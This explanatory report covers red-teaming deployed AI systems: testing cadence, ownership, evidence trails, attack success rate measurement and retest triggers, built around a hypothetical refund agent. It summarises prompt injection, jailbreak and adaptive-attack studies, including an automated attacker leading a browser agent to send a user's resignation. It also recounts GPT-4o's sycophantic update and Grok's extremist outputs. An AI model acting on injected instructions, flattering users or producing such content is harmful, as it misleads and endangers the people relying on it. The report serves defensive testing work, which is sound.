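# Red-teaming deployed AI systems: how often to test, who should own the work and what evidence to keep

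## What does it mean to red-team an AI system that is already in use?

Red teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find ways to make it fail or cause harm. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the name to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. The RAND Corporation also used red for the Soviet Union in its Cold War simulations, and in the 1980s the US National Security Agency pioneered red teams that tested the security of classified systems. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term unless they had worked in the military or in security. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

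Official definitions still differ. *Artificial intelligence red-teaming*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", often in a controlled environment and together with the system's developers. Spring and Bawa, in *AI Red Teaming*, a post for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reserve the term for evaluation by third parties. The international standards bodies ISO/IEC plan a technical specification that would set common terminology. NIST's wider definition is more practical, because the narrow one would exclude the work that Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe, in which Microsoft's own staff red-teamed more than 100 of the company's generative AI products.

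A system in use has real customers, real records and live connections to other software, and a laboratory rarely reproduces all of them. The system also keeps changing after each test, which is one reason test results go out of date.

### The parts of a deployed system

Testers attack a whole product, and the model is only one part of it. For example, a hypothetical shop might have a customer-service agent that can issue refunds of up to $200. The agent uses a language model that the shop rents from an AI company. In the system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before every conversation, the shop tells the model to be polite, follow the returns policy and never refund more than $200. The model can also call tools, which are functions in other software, here an order lookup and a refund function. Before the model replies, the system retrieves data such as the text of the returns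 policy. Separate programs called filters block abusive or suspicious text on its way in or out. Permissions determine which records and accounts the system can reach.

A deployed system can be unsafe even if its model declines harmful requests and follows its instructions. Suppose the order lookup returns any order whose number a customer types in, without checking whose order it is. The agent will then give out a stranger's address. The fault is in the lookup, so retraining the model would be a poor way to fix it. The $200 limit also depends on the software around the model. Someone who fools the model can get past a limit that is only written in the system prompt, but if the payment software enforces it, the shop can lose no more than $200 at a time.

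Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that most AI systems consist of one or more models inside many layers of traditional software, and that attackers go for the weakest link, whether it is a model or traditional software. Components that are each safe alone can be vulnerable in combination, but with the right controls, engineers can also build a secure system out of insecure parts. In one of the Microsoft cases that Bullwinkel and colleagues report, the weakness in an AI product for processing video was an outdated piece of ordinary software, which a team testing only the model would have missed.

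So the same model can be nearly harmless in one product and dangerous in another. Two more invented systems illustrate this. A notes summariser turns meeting transcripts into notes for staff. It can misreport a decision or repeat a confidential remark, but it cannot send, buy or delete anything. A payments agent can move money between company accounts, where a single wrong transfer may be large and hard to reverse. Companies often sort their systems into risk tiers based on how likely a failure is and how much harm it could do. Here the notes summariser is low risk, the refund agent medium and the payments agent high.

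### Benchmarks, monitoring and penetration tests

Red teaming is used alongside several other kinds of checks and does not replace any of them. A benchmark evaluation gives a model a fixed set of tasks and scores the answers, usually automatically. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies. It describes red teaming as the adversarial probing of systems for vulnerabilities and excludes it from its scope as a separate activity. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* recommends benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or money, but acknowledges that benchmarks cannot meet every objective.

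Live monitoring means observing a system as people use it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) uses "monitoring" more broadly, for any measurement after launch, which would include repeated red teaming. The narrower sense is more useful here because it distinguishes waiting for problems to appear in ordinary use from deliberately looking for them.

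Conventional penetration testing is the closest relative. NIST's *penetration testing* entry describes evaluators who imitate real attacks in order to get round the security features of an application, system or network. For the refund agent, the four methods would divide the work roughly like this:

| Method | Would catch | Would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark evaluation | A new model version that misreads the returns policy more often than the old one | A customer who adapts a false story to each reply until the agent pays |
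| Live monitoring | A sudden jump in refunds over one weekend | A weakness that nobody has used yet |
| Penetration test | An order database open to the internet | An agent that grants a refund because of persuasive wording, with every security control working as designed |
| Red teaming | A repeatable way to get a refund against policy | A slow decline in the quality of everyday answers |

The division between the last two rows is partly a matter of habit. A literature review that Sinha and colleagues draw on covered 69 papers on conventional red teams and 99 on AI red teams. None of the conventional teams had exploited an AI component. All of the AI teams had, but none reported scanning or agreeing on scope beforehand, which are both routine in computer security. An attacker would not stick to one approach, so a deployed product needs people with both sets of skills.

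A pilot study by NIST (2025) also gives some direct evidence that different tests give different pictures of the same product. It put three applications through model testing with fixed prompts, red teaming by people trying to break the applications' rules, and field testing by people using them in realistic ways. Each test produced a risk score out of 10, with higher meaning worse. A travel planner scored 0.72 on the fixed prompts, 2.88 under red teaming and 2.36 in field testing, so the fixed prompts alone would have made it look nearly free of risk. A meal planner scored worse on the fixed prompts (6.30) than under red teaming (3.39), and an application meant to discuss television series without spoilers got its worst score, 4.29, in field testing. The pilot cannot show which method is best, because it tested only one application per task and its scores blend expert labels with testers'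 opinions, but it does count against relying on any one method.

### Testing the organisation as well

Majumdar and colleagues would broaden the scope of red teaming further. They argue that it began as a critical-thinking exercise for challenging a plan and its assumptions, but that in AI it has narrowed to finding flaws in models. They propose two main levels of red teaming. The micro level attacks the model, while the macro level examines the system across seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. They add a "meta" level above both for risks that arise when the technology, the organisation and its surroundings interact.

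For a system already in use, the later stages matter most. Many of the questions there concern people and procedures, and a transcript of attacks on the model would not reveal weaknesses in these. Can the shop go back to last week's version if an update causes problems? Do the alarms go off so often that staff have stopped reading them? Would an incident procedure written for server failures help if the agent started approving the wrong refunds? When the shop retires the agent, what happens to the stored conversations, and which other processes depend on it?

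The paper argues its case without an experiment that compares broad campaigns with narrow ones. It concedes that coordination across an organisation is hard, and that methods from computer security may not transfer to systems whose behaviour is probabilistic. A team that may question everything can also easily fail to finish its work. Still, the paper's main point is persuasive for deployed products, because the stranger's address and the unenforced refund limit both lie outside the model and result from decisions that somebody made or neglected to make.

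### One campaign from start to finish

A campaign is a single red-team exercise with a scope, a team, a start and an end. The scope comes first. For the refund agent, it would name the exact version under test, the parts the team may attack, the things it must leave alone (such as real customers' money) and the person who gave permission. Setting the scope requires understanding what the system can do and where it is applied, which is the first lesson Bullwinkel and colleagues draw from their work. A team that doesn't know the agent can issue refunds may test for offensive language and miss attacks that trigger improper refunds.

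Next the team writes down its threat assumptions: who the attacker is, what they know, what access they have and how many tries they get. An ordinary customer with a shop account calls for different tests than a dishonest employee who can edit the returns policy.

The team then attempts the attacks by hand, by program or both. It records each attempt with its settings and repeats it, because the same input to an AI system can produce different outputs. Spring and Bawa point out that ordinary software can be unpredictable too, so the need for repeated trials is less novel than people in AI tend to suppose.

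Scoring means deciding which attempts worked. This is simple when the forbidden result is an action such as a refund, because testers can check whether it appears in the shop's accounts. It is much harder when the result is something the system says. In the NIST pilot, annotators had to judge 741 times whether an application had broken its rules, and in 111 of those cases they could not tell. These counts are from before NIST calibrated the answers.

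The usual summary figure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that produce the forbidden result under stated conditions. Suppose the team picks 20 kinds of improper refund and tries each one 10 times. Of the 200 attempts, 12 succeed:

attack success rate = 12 ÷ 200 = 6%

Now suppose someone counts the kinds of refund that the team obtained at least once. The success rate would be 10% if the 12 successes fell on just two of the 20 kinds, and 60% if they fell on 12 different kinds, even with the same agent, attacks and raw count. The measured rate also depends on the judge, meaning the person or program that decides what counts as a success. An automated judge that wrongly flags one in twenty harmless replies would add about nine false successes and raise the original measured rate from 6% to nearly 11%.

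Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of attack success rates fail for reasons like these. For a comparison to be meaningful, the two rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, which depends on the attacker's goals and resources, the definition of success and how repeated tries are counted. Each rate must also validly measure its quantity. In medicine, they point out, nobody would accept a new treatment as better because its two-year survival rate was higher than the old treatment's three-year rate. An attack success rate of 6% in a report to the board is therefore close to meaningless unless the report also explains what was measured and how.

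Testers write up their successes in the report as findings. A finding is a weakness shown by a test and recorded so that others can reproduce it. Next comes remediation, the work of removing or reducing the weakness, which in AI is often partial. Sinha and colleagues note that many of the best-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix, whereas a small code change often fixes a conventional bug. They recommend layers of defence around the model. For the shop, that could mean enforcing the limit in the payment software, or sending a customer's second refund in a month to a member of staff. Sometimes the right decision is to accept the weakness. A risk acceptance records that decision, the name of someone with the authority to make it, and the date it lapses.

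Finally, the team retests the system by repeating the attack, with variations, to see whether the weakness is gone. The variations matter because a repair may block only the exact wording in the report. Even if 200 independent attempts all fail, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The team then keeps the old attack as a regression test and reruns it after later changes in case the weakness returns. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe repeated rounds of attack and repair as break-fix cycles, and they do not expect the work of securing an AI system ever to be complete.

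### When to test, who answers for it and what to keep

If the work has no natural end, someone has to decide what starts each round. Scheduled testing repeats campaigns at a fixed interval, such as every quarter. Change-triggered testing starts when the system changes or when the company learns of a new kind of attack. Continuous testing runs automated attacks daily or on every change, and people review the results. A company can combine all three, and the payments agent needs more of them than the notes summariser.

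Responsibility is harder to assign because two parties are usually involved in one product. The developer trains the model, and the deployer builds it into a product or puts it to use. In the refund example, the AI company is the developer and the shop is the deployer, though one firm can be both. Rao and colleagues, citing an index of transparency among model developers, note that developers do not know how people use their models unless deployers learn this through monitoring or from customers and pass it on. Deployers can rarely examine the inside of the model. The shop is the only party that can test the complete agent, with its own instructions, tools and permissions, but it may need the developer to fix a weakness in the model itself.

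Anyone who runs such a system therefore has to decide when to test it, who is responsible for the testing and what records to keep. The testing programme needs a named owner, one person who answers for it and reports its findings, whether the attackers are colleagues or an outside firm. It also needs an evidence trail, the linked records of what the team tested, what it found, what managers decided and what engineers fixed. Without those records, a shop that changes its model in March cannot tell whether the 6% from January still applies to the agent its customers now use.

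## How quickly does a red-team result go out of date?

The shop's 6% result from January can go out of date in two ways. Someone may change the agent, for example by giving it a new model version, new instructions, another tool, different data or wider permissions. Or attackers may learn new techniques or get stronger AI to help them, even if the agent stays the same. The shop can look up when the agent changed, but it gets no notice when attackers improve.

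Evidence that an attack works also tends to stay valid longer than evidence that attacks fail. If the team shows in January that a certain false story gets a refund, that will normally remain true until someone changes the agent. A finding that no attack worked, which is the result a manager would most like to rely on, is more fragile because either a change to the agent or a better attacker can overturn it.

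### When the system changes

The effect of a change depends on which part of the system changes. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) sorts weaknesses into eight stages, from data collection to maintenance. If a shop gives its agent one new permission, an old, trivial finding may become serious even if the model stays the same. Data can also change without a release. If the agent starts to read customer reviews, anyone who can post a review can give it text to read.

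Two incidents from 2025 show how quickly a good test result can go out of date. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and made it noticeably more sycophantic: it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could tell that something was wrong. They edited the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some users therefore had the faulty version for about five days.

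The tests before launch had mostly looked good. OpenAI had run its usual offline evaluations and an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The A/B test suggested that people liked the update, but some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched anyway, and later called this "the wrong call". The update combined several changes, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model flatter users.

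A retest that only repeated old attacks would probably have missed the sycophancy. OpenAI's launch-blocking safety evaluations dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of its launch tests tracked sycophancy, so there was no earlier result to compare with. Testers who spent an afternoon posing as anxious or angry users might well have caught it, since colleagues who simply talked to the model had noticed something. They would still have needed a rule for how much flattery is too much, and someone willing to stop the launch over it. Testing on a new account could also have understated the problem, because OpenAI found that users' stored memories sometimes made the flattery worse.

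The second incident involved Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's account. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July 2025, an update to the code around Grok restored outdated instructions, including ones to match the tone of the post it was answering and not to fear offending people. Grok began to echo extremist posts, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Staff saw the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, and the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. Staff identified the lines responsible by experimenting with the instructions.

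xAI described the fault as "independent of the underlying language model", in the statement that KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reproduces. A test of the model alone would therefore have passed both before and after the update. A test of the whole product would very probably have failed, because the fault was not subtle and some of the Nazi references came without any prompting. There was an even cheaper check. Someone could have compared the full instructions that reached the model before and after the update, and the old lines would have stood out without a single attack. But engineers have to think of an edit to upstream code as a change to the AI system, and a retest rule that mentions only new models would not prompt them to.

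Both accounts come from the companies themselves, which have an interest in presenting a failure as a single fixable fault, but the dates and durations are still informative. In each case the earlier evidence lost its value on the day of the change, and a quarterly test could easily have missed the whole episode.

### Comparing one version with the next

A developer can change a model without changing its name. Chen, Zaharia and Zou showed in 2023 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each behaved quite differently on the same tasks between versions released only months apart. Those models are long out of date, but anyone who rents a model from a developer still faces this problem.

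A more recent comparison, *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), put three Anthropic models through automated attacks drawn from a list of 7,826 forbidden requests. Five judge models from different vendors reviewed each apparent success, which counted only if at least four agreed. The most effective family of attacks succeeded on 8.5% of requests against Opus 4.8, 5.0% against Fable 5 and 8.8% against Fable 5.1, so the newest version did no better than the oldest on this measure. The models also failed in different places. A deployer that moved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5.1 could not assume that its old findings still described the product, even though the two success rates were nearly equal.

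The rise from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is harder to interpret. The researchers used a different attacker model in the Fable 5.1 round, so the difference could come from the target, the attacker or both. They also ran only part of one campaign against Fable 5, so that campaign's result for Fable 5 is a lower bound. These figures therefore don't show that the update made the model less safe.

The shop can avoid this confusion if it still has access to the old version. Suppose its attacks succeeded 6% of the time in January, and newer attacks on a new model succeed 10% of the time in March. The shop then runs the newer attacks on the January version and gets 9%. Better attacks account for three of the four extra percentage points, and the new model accounts for one. With 200 attempts per test, a one-point difference could easily be chance, so a real comparison would need many more attempts. The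 shop cannot make this comparison if the developer has already withdrawn the old model.

### When the attackers change

AI models now do much of the work of an attack, so attackers improve when models do. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They trained 22 models to stop refusing harmful work, then had them attack 29 target models using four known methods, for a total of more than 600 attacker-target pairs. Each attacker got up to 25 tries at each of 50 forbidden requests, and an attack counted as successful if any try worked.

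The researchers rated every model by its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. More capable models were better attackers, almost in proportion to their scores. Against a given target, the success rate followed an S-shaped curve that depended on the gap between the two scores:

logit(success rate) = k × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] + b

Here logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), which converts the range from 0 to 1 into an unbounded scale. The median curve across targets had k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. For a target that scores 50% and never changes, the formula predicts that an attacker scoring 40% will succeed on about 18% of requests, one scoring 50% on 31%, and one scoring 60% on 48%. A passing result against the weakest attacker would therefore be little evidence of safety once the stronger attackers were available.

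The researchers compared many models at one time and did not follow a single product as attackers improved. Four early Llama models, from Meta, also resisted attacks far better than their scores predicted, perhaps because of heavier safety training. Still, Panfilov and colleagues sensibly advise companies to re-evaluate the systems they already use when someone releases a much stronger open model, because anyone can download an open model and remove its safeguards.

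The UK government's AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber skills of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. A deployer that reads about a leap in a closed model's abilities might have about half a year before attackers can download something similar. This is a rough guide at best, because the lag was measured on cyber skills, and Panfilov and colleagues found that success at manipulating other models tracked knowledge of social science more closely than technical knowledge.

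The leaps have been large. In December 2025, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* described a simulated computer network with nine stages for an attacker to complete. Models increasingly managed the easiest of the first three stages but rarely completed the other two. A year later, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest network the institute had built, according to *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026).

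A red-team result depends on the attackers' technique as well as raw capability. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak gets a model to break its own safety rules, while a prompt injection hides instructions in material that the system reads, such as an email. For most of the defences, the attack success rates originally reported were near zero. The team adapted its attacks to each defence and used a lot of computing power, and most of the defences then failed more than 90% of the time. One defence let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks but 96% of the adapted ones. The most resistant of four filters failed 71% of the time.

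The attacks on these defences used existing ideas, applied with more care, so the defences had not weakened over time. The original figures had probably never been good estimates of what a determined attacker could do. A company that sees its attack success rate jump after hiring a better team should consider whether its earlier tests were too weak before it blames the latest update. The test conditions were also harsh. In some tests the attacker could see a filter's confidence score, which a customer of the shop could not. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence could be broken and deliberately did not consider how much it would cost.

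They also held a contest with more than 500 human participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the participants collectively succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. Panfilov and colleagues had forecast that human red-teamers would become less effective as models surpassed their abilities, but this evidence suggests that had not yet happened by late 2025.

Automated attackers have improved since then. *AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, April 2026) used an AI agent to rewrite whole attack programs, whereas earlier tools mostly adjusted the wording of each attempt. On models the agent had not practised on, this raised the average success rate by 17 percentage points over the strongest existing method, without specialised hardware or human labelling. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained specifically for red teaming, which can apply lessons from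 one task to the next. *SIR* (2026) tested three leading agents that operate a computer on a user's behalf, and found that an agent that looked robust against fixed attacks could still fail against an attacker that learned from its own failures. When that attacker succeeded, it needed on average only 1.2 to 3.2 runs.

A team that reruns last year's attack tools may see the success rate fall only because the agent has learned to resist those particular tools, even as it becomes easier to beat with current ones. Regression tests are still worth running, but they only check whether old weaknesses have returned.

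The ordinary software around a model is facing more attacks too. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks assisted by AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were using automated frameworks originally designed for red teaming, often with cheap open models. The agency saw them exploiting the same kinds of weakness as before, but faster, more cheaply and more persistently. A forgotten key or unprotected interface that might once have gone unnoticed for years could now be found in minutes.

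The agency was writing about cyberattacks in general and did not measure attacks on AI safeguards, but the shop's leaky order lookup is the kind of familiar weakness it had in mind. If the shop accepted that risk in January because nobody was likely to find the leak by chance, that reason is now much weaker, even though the lookup hasn't changed.

### Why some results last longer than others

Some safeguards are getting harder to beat. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* also compares two leading models released six months apart, by how long expert testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across many forbidden requests. They needed 10 minutes for the earlier model, using an attack that was already public, and more than seven hours for the later one, roughly 40 times as long, because they had to develop a new attack. They still beat the safeguards on both models, as testers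 had on every other system the institute had tested.

A result that took experts seven hours to overturn should generally outlast one that took ten minutes. But if someone publishes the seven-hour attack, the next person may need only ten minutes to repeat it, unless the developer has blocked it by then. How long the later model's result lasts therefore depends on how quickly the developer routinely finds and fixes such attacks.

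The gains are also uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the institute's team, describes one model that took about five hours to break on requests related to biological weapons and about ten minutes on other harmful requests. Recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours to break. Davies described time to attack as a rough measure. Davies also noted that whenever defenders had made progress, the institute's own attackers had found more sophisticated methods.

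The strongest evidence for durable safeguards dates from July 2026. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested four leading models under identical conditions to measure the cost of making each one reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while breaking those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 per model. Fable 5 is also one of the models that gave harmful answers to 5.0% of requests in the comparison of Anthropic versions. The two results are compatible, because a model can occasionally give harmful answers across a long list of topics without providing dependable help with a weapon. A deployer that quoted only one result would give a misleading picture.

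The evidence conflicts on whether more capable models are safer. Panfilov and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much less often once a target was more capable than its attacker. The AI Security Institute, using human attackers from a public competition, found almost no relation between a model's capability and its robustness (R² = 0.097, so capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation). The difference may come from the choice of attackers, since a model can outmatch a fixed AI attacker but not a large crowd of people. The institute attributes the gains it saw mostly to the money and effort that companies put into defences, and the heavily trained Llama models fit that explanation. A high benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a deployer's clean result from last year still holds.

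Most of this progress does little for the refund agent. Developers have put some of their strongest defences around biological misuse, and the shop is responsible for enforcing its own refund policy. Without evidence to the contrary, the shop should assume that rules written only in the system prompt are closer to the ten-minute end of the range. A limit in the payment software should last longer, though it can still fail if someone edits the code or widens the agent's permissions.

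### Which changes call for a retest

None of these studies followed one unchanged product for a year under steadily improving attacks, so they can't establish a half-life for red-team results. The evidence suggests more loosely that a change to the system can invalidate a result within hours, while better attackers tend to make it less reliable over months, with a sudden drop if someone publishes an attack that works.

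The table below applies this to a system like the refund agent. Its recommendations are a judgement based on the cases above, and some laws have their own definitions of a significant change. "Targeted" means fresh attacks on the affected part and everything it connects to, plus the regression tests. "Full" means a new campaign on the whole product. The team should test small changes in combination if they are released together, since OpenAI's changes had each looked harmless on their own.

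| Change | What it invalidates | How much to retest |
|---|---|---|
| New model version or a different model | Every attack success rate and every clean result that relied on the model's judgement | Full for medium and high risk; targeted for low risk |
| Edited system prompt, or code that assembles it | Results on tone, refusals and any rule that exists only in the prompt | Compare the complete instructions before and after, then targeted |
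| New tool or wider permissions | Past severity ratings, and any finding dismissed because the agent could do no harm | Targeted; full if the agent can now move money, delete records or contact outsiders |
| New data source, new stored memory, or more people able to write to either | Clean results on prompt injection and on leaks of private data | Targeted, with realistic stored data and not just an empty test account |
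| New or adjusted filter | Rates measured with the old filter, including the share of harmless requests it blocked | Targeted, with attacks adapted to the new filter |
| Change to ordinary software, such as the order lookup or refund limit | Results that relied on that control | Conventional security test of the component, then a short test through the agent |
| News of an attack that works on similar systems | Clean results for that kind of attack | The new attack and variations of it, within days for high-risk systems |
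| Release of a much stronger open model | Clean results obtained with weaker attackers, and risk acceptances that assumed an attack would be difficult | Repeat the most serious attack goals with the stronger model; full if the success rate rises clearly |

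## What do scheduled and continuous testing each find?

A shop that retested its refund agent after every significant change could easily need several rounds of testing a week. It cannot assemble a team of testers that often, so most of the retesting has to use automated attacks. Scheduled campaigns, in which people spend days or weeks attacking the product, happen much less often.

Timing and method are separate choices. A company can run an automated test once a quarter or keep human testers at work all year. In practice, frequent testing is mostly automated and deep campaigns are mostly human. As a result, most of the evidence compares human attackers with automated ones and is only indirectly about timing.

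### How continuous testing works

Continuous testing starts with a library of past attacks. For the refund agent, each entry would record an attack that once worked, the version it worked on and the forbidden result it produced. Some old attacks are more useful than others. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), Dziemian, Lin and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from a public competition on 15 models. Attacks that had beaten the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A shop with a small budget should therefore keep the attacks that beat its most resistant past version, and run each one several times because saved attacks often failed even on the model they had originally beaten.

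Next, an AI model generates new attacks. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes the basic arrangement, in which one model writes attacks, the target responds and an evaluator labels the successes. Developers can then train the attacking model on those labels. Models trained this way tend to produce many versions of the same idea, so some developers also reward variety. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead ran teams of AI agents that shared notes and saw each other's best attempts. They added successful attacks to a store of strategies for later runs.

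The attacks should run against a copy of the product with fake customers and fake money. The software must restore this copy after each attempt, since a refund or stored memory left over from one attack could change the result of the next.

An automatic judge then decides which attempts worked. Ordinary code can check whether a refund was issued, but for harmful replies the judge is usually another AI model. *ACEA* (2026) combines both methods. If testers have declared in advance what evidence would prove success, the system counts an attempt that produces that evidence as successful, and the AI model scores only the remaining attempts. The system also records the matching evidence so that a person can check the verdict later.

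An alert threshold determines which results reach a person, and the shop needs two kinds. A verified refund above $200 should raise an alert the first time it happens. A change in the overall success rate should raise one only if it is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

A person then triages each result, checking whether it is real, whether the weakness is new and how much harm it could do. They also look for attempts that never reached the agent because of a timeout or a broken connection, since these can be miscounted as successful resistance. Confirmed cases go to the engineers as findings and, with some variations, into the library as regression tests, and the loop begins again.

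### What automated attackers have found

Google's experience shows why companies automate testing and how automated results can mislead. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that staff found the first successful injections by hand. Manual testing then could not keep up, because the model's behaviour varied from run to run and new versions arrived quickly. The team built automated attacks that run continuously against past, current and future versions.

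In the reported scenarios, Gemini had access to an invented secret, such as a passport number, and the attacker controlled an email or calendar entry that Gemini would read. An attack succeeded only if Gemini sent the secret out through a working function call. The software refined each attack on one set of conversations and tested it on another. Creating a highly successful attack on an undefended Gemini 2.0 cost less than $10.

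Google then trained Gemini 2.5 to resist such attacks. On 1,799 test prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. But when the team developed new attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself, the best one still worked 94.6% of the time in a calendar scenario. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 18% covers a large set of saved attacks and the 94.6% is for the best new attack in a single scenario. Another of the team's automated methods scored 0% in that same scenario, so a company that used only that method would have found no successful attacks, even though a different method nearly always succeeded.

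The team tested the model without the other safeguards in Google's products, so these rates do not measure how often an attacker would succeed against a customer. Adding a warning to the model's instructions cut the 94.6% rate to 6.2%.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the whole loop in use on a product, a web browser with an agent that can click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI trained an AI attacker by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. The attacker could try an idea on a simulated agent, see how the agent reasoned and acted, and revise the attack several times before committing to it.

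OpenAI's automated attacker learned to lead the Atlas agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks the attacker had found, released it to all Atlas users and strengthened the safeguards around it.

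Some of the attack strategies had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports. This is good evidence that automation can find things people miss. It doesn't show how often, because OpenAI didn't publish success rates or the size of the human campaign. The automated attacker also had access to the agent's private reasoning, which a company renting a model usually doesn't have. According to Kurakin and colleagues, the later GPT-Red went further by using the attacker in self-play to make the defending model more robust.

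Most deployers will use a ready-made tool. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on 46 scenarios in 10 open-source applications, including shopping and banking assistants. Separate software verified each success, for example by checking whether an outgoing email contained real customer data. The tools succeeded between 21.0% and 25.4% of the time, and at least one tool succeeded in 18 of the 46 scenarios. In the other 28, the agent may have resisted, or the tools may not have attacked it well enough, and a clean report from any tool has the same two possible explanations.

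### What a scheduled human campaign adds

Bullwinkel and colleagues had run more than 80 red-teaming operations at Microsoft by October 2024. There were too many products to test entirely by hand, so the team built PyRIT, a free toolkit that generates attacks, runs them and scores the responses. They still consider people essential for choosing which risks matter, designing attacks on a whole system and recognising new kinds of harm. PyRIT is one of the four tools in the GreyZone comparison.

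In one Microsoft operation, the team wrote attacks by hand that chained weaknesses in several parts of a product to extract private user data. Another operation examined how a chatbot treated people who were grieving or thinking of harming themselves. Microsoft was still working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for what would count as a bad reply. Until those guidelines exist, an automated judge has no standard to apply. The team also found AI judges adequate for simple tasks such as spotting hate speech, but less reliable in medicine and cybersecurity, where it called in specialists. These lessons come from experience, and Microsoft did not compare manual and automated testing under controlled conditions.

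Knowledge of the setting matters just as much for the refund agent. An automated attacker with the goal of obtaining a refund above $200 may try thousands of stories and never ask for a $500 gift card, because nobody listed gift cards as a forbidden result. A tester who has worked on a returns desk might think of it on the first morning. The same tester might spend a week building a believable purchase history before asking for anything improper. Automated attackers can also manage long tasks, as the Atlas example shows, but someone has to give them the goal and a realistic setting.

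*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) adds that automated testers can share the blind spots of the models they test. If the target model doesn't detect that a remark is insulting in a particular culture, a similar model acting as attacker or judge may not detect it either.

Public competitions show what large numbers of human attackers can do. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes one that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models. The organisers released 44 scenarios in weekly waves. An automatic judge scored the attempts first, and human experts decided appeals. More than 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded, and participants broke every model's rules in every kind of behaviour tested.

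The organisers then selected 4,700 of the strongest attacks and reran them on 19 models, some of which had not been in the competition. Most models broke their rules in nearly all the scenarios within 10 to 100 tries. A month of human work had therefore produced a set of attacks that automated tests could reuse. Few companies could attract 2,000 attackers, and a campaign by three employees would produce far fewer attacks.

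In the later competition that Dziemian and colleagues report, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout, so the participants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked. However, many successes reused the same idea, so the number of distinct weaknesses may have grown more slowly. The researchers also found five families of attack that worked across many scenarios with little rewording. In four of the five, one person had written every example. The choice of testers may therefore matter as much as the length of a campaign.

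### Do people or machines find more?

The most direct comparison is still the one by Nasr and colleagues, which covers 29 scenarios. People together broke all of them, while an automated search with up to 800 tries at each broke 69%. But a scenario counted as broken by people if anyone in the crowd broke it, whereas the search ran only once and might have done much better with several fresh starts.

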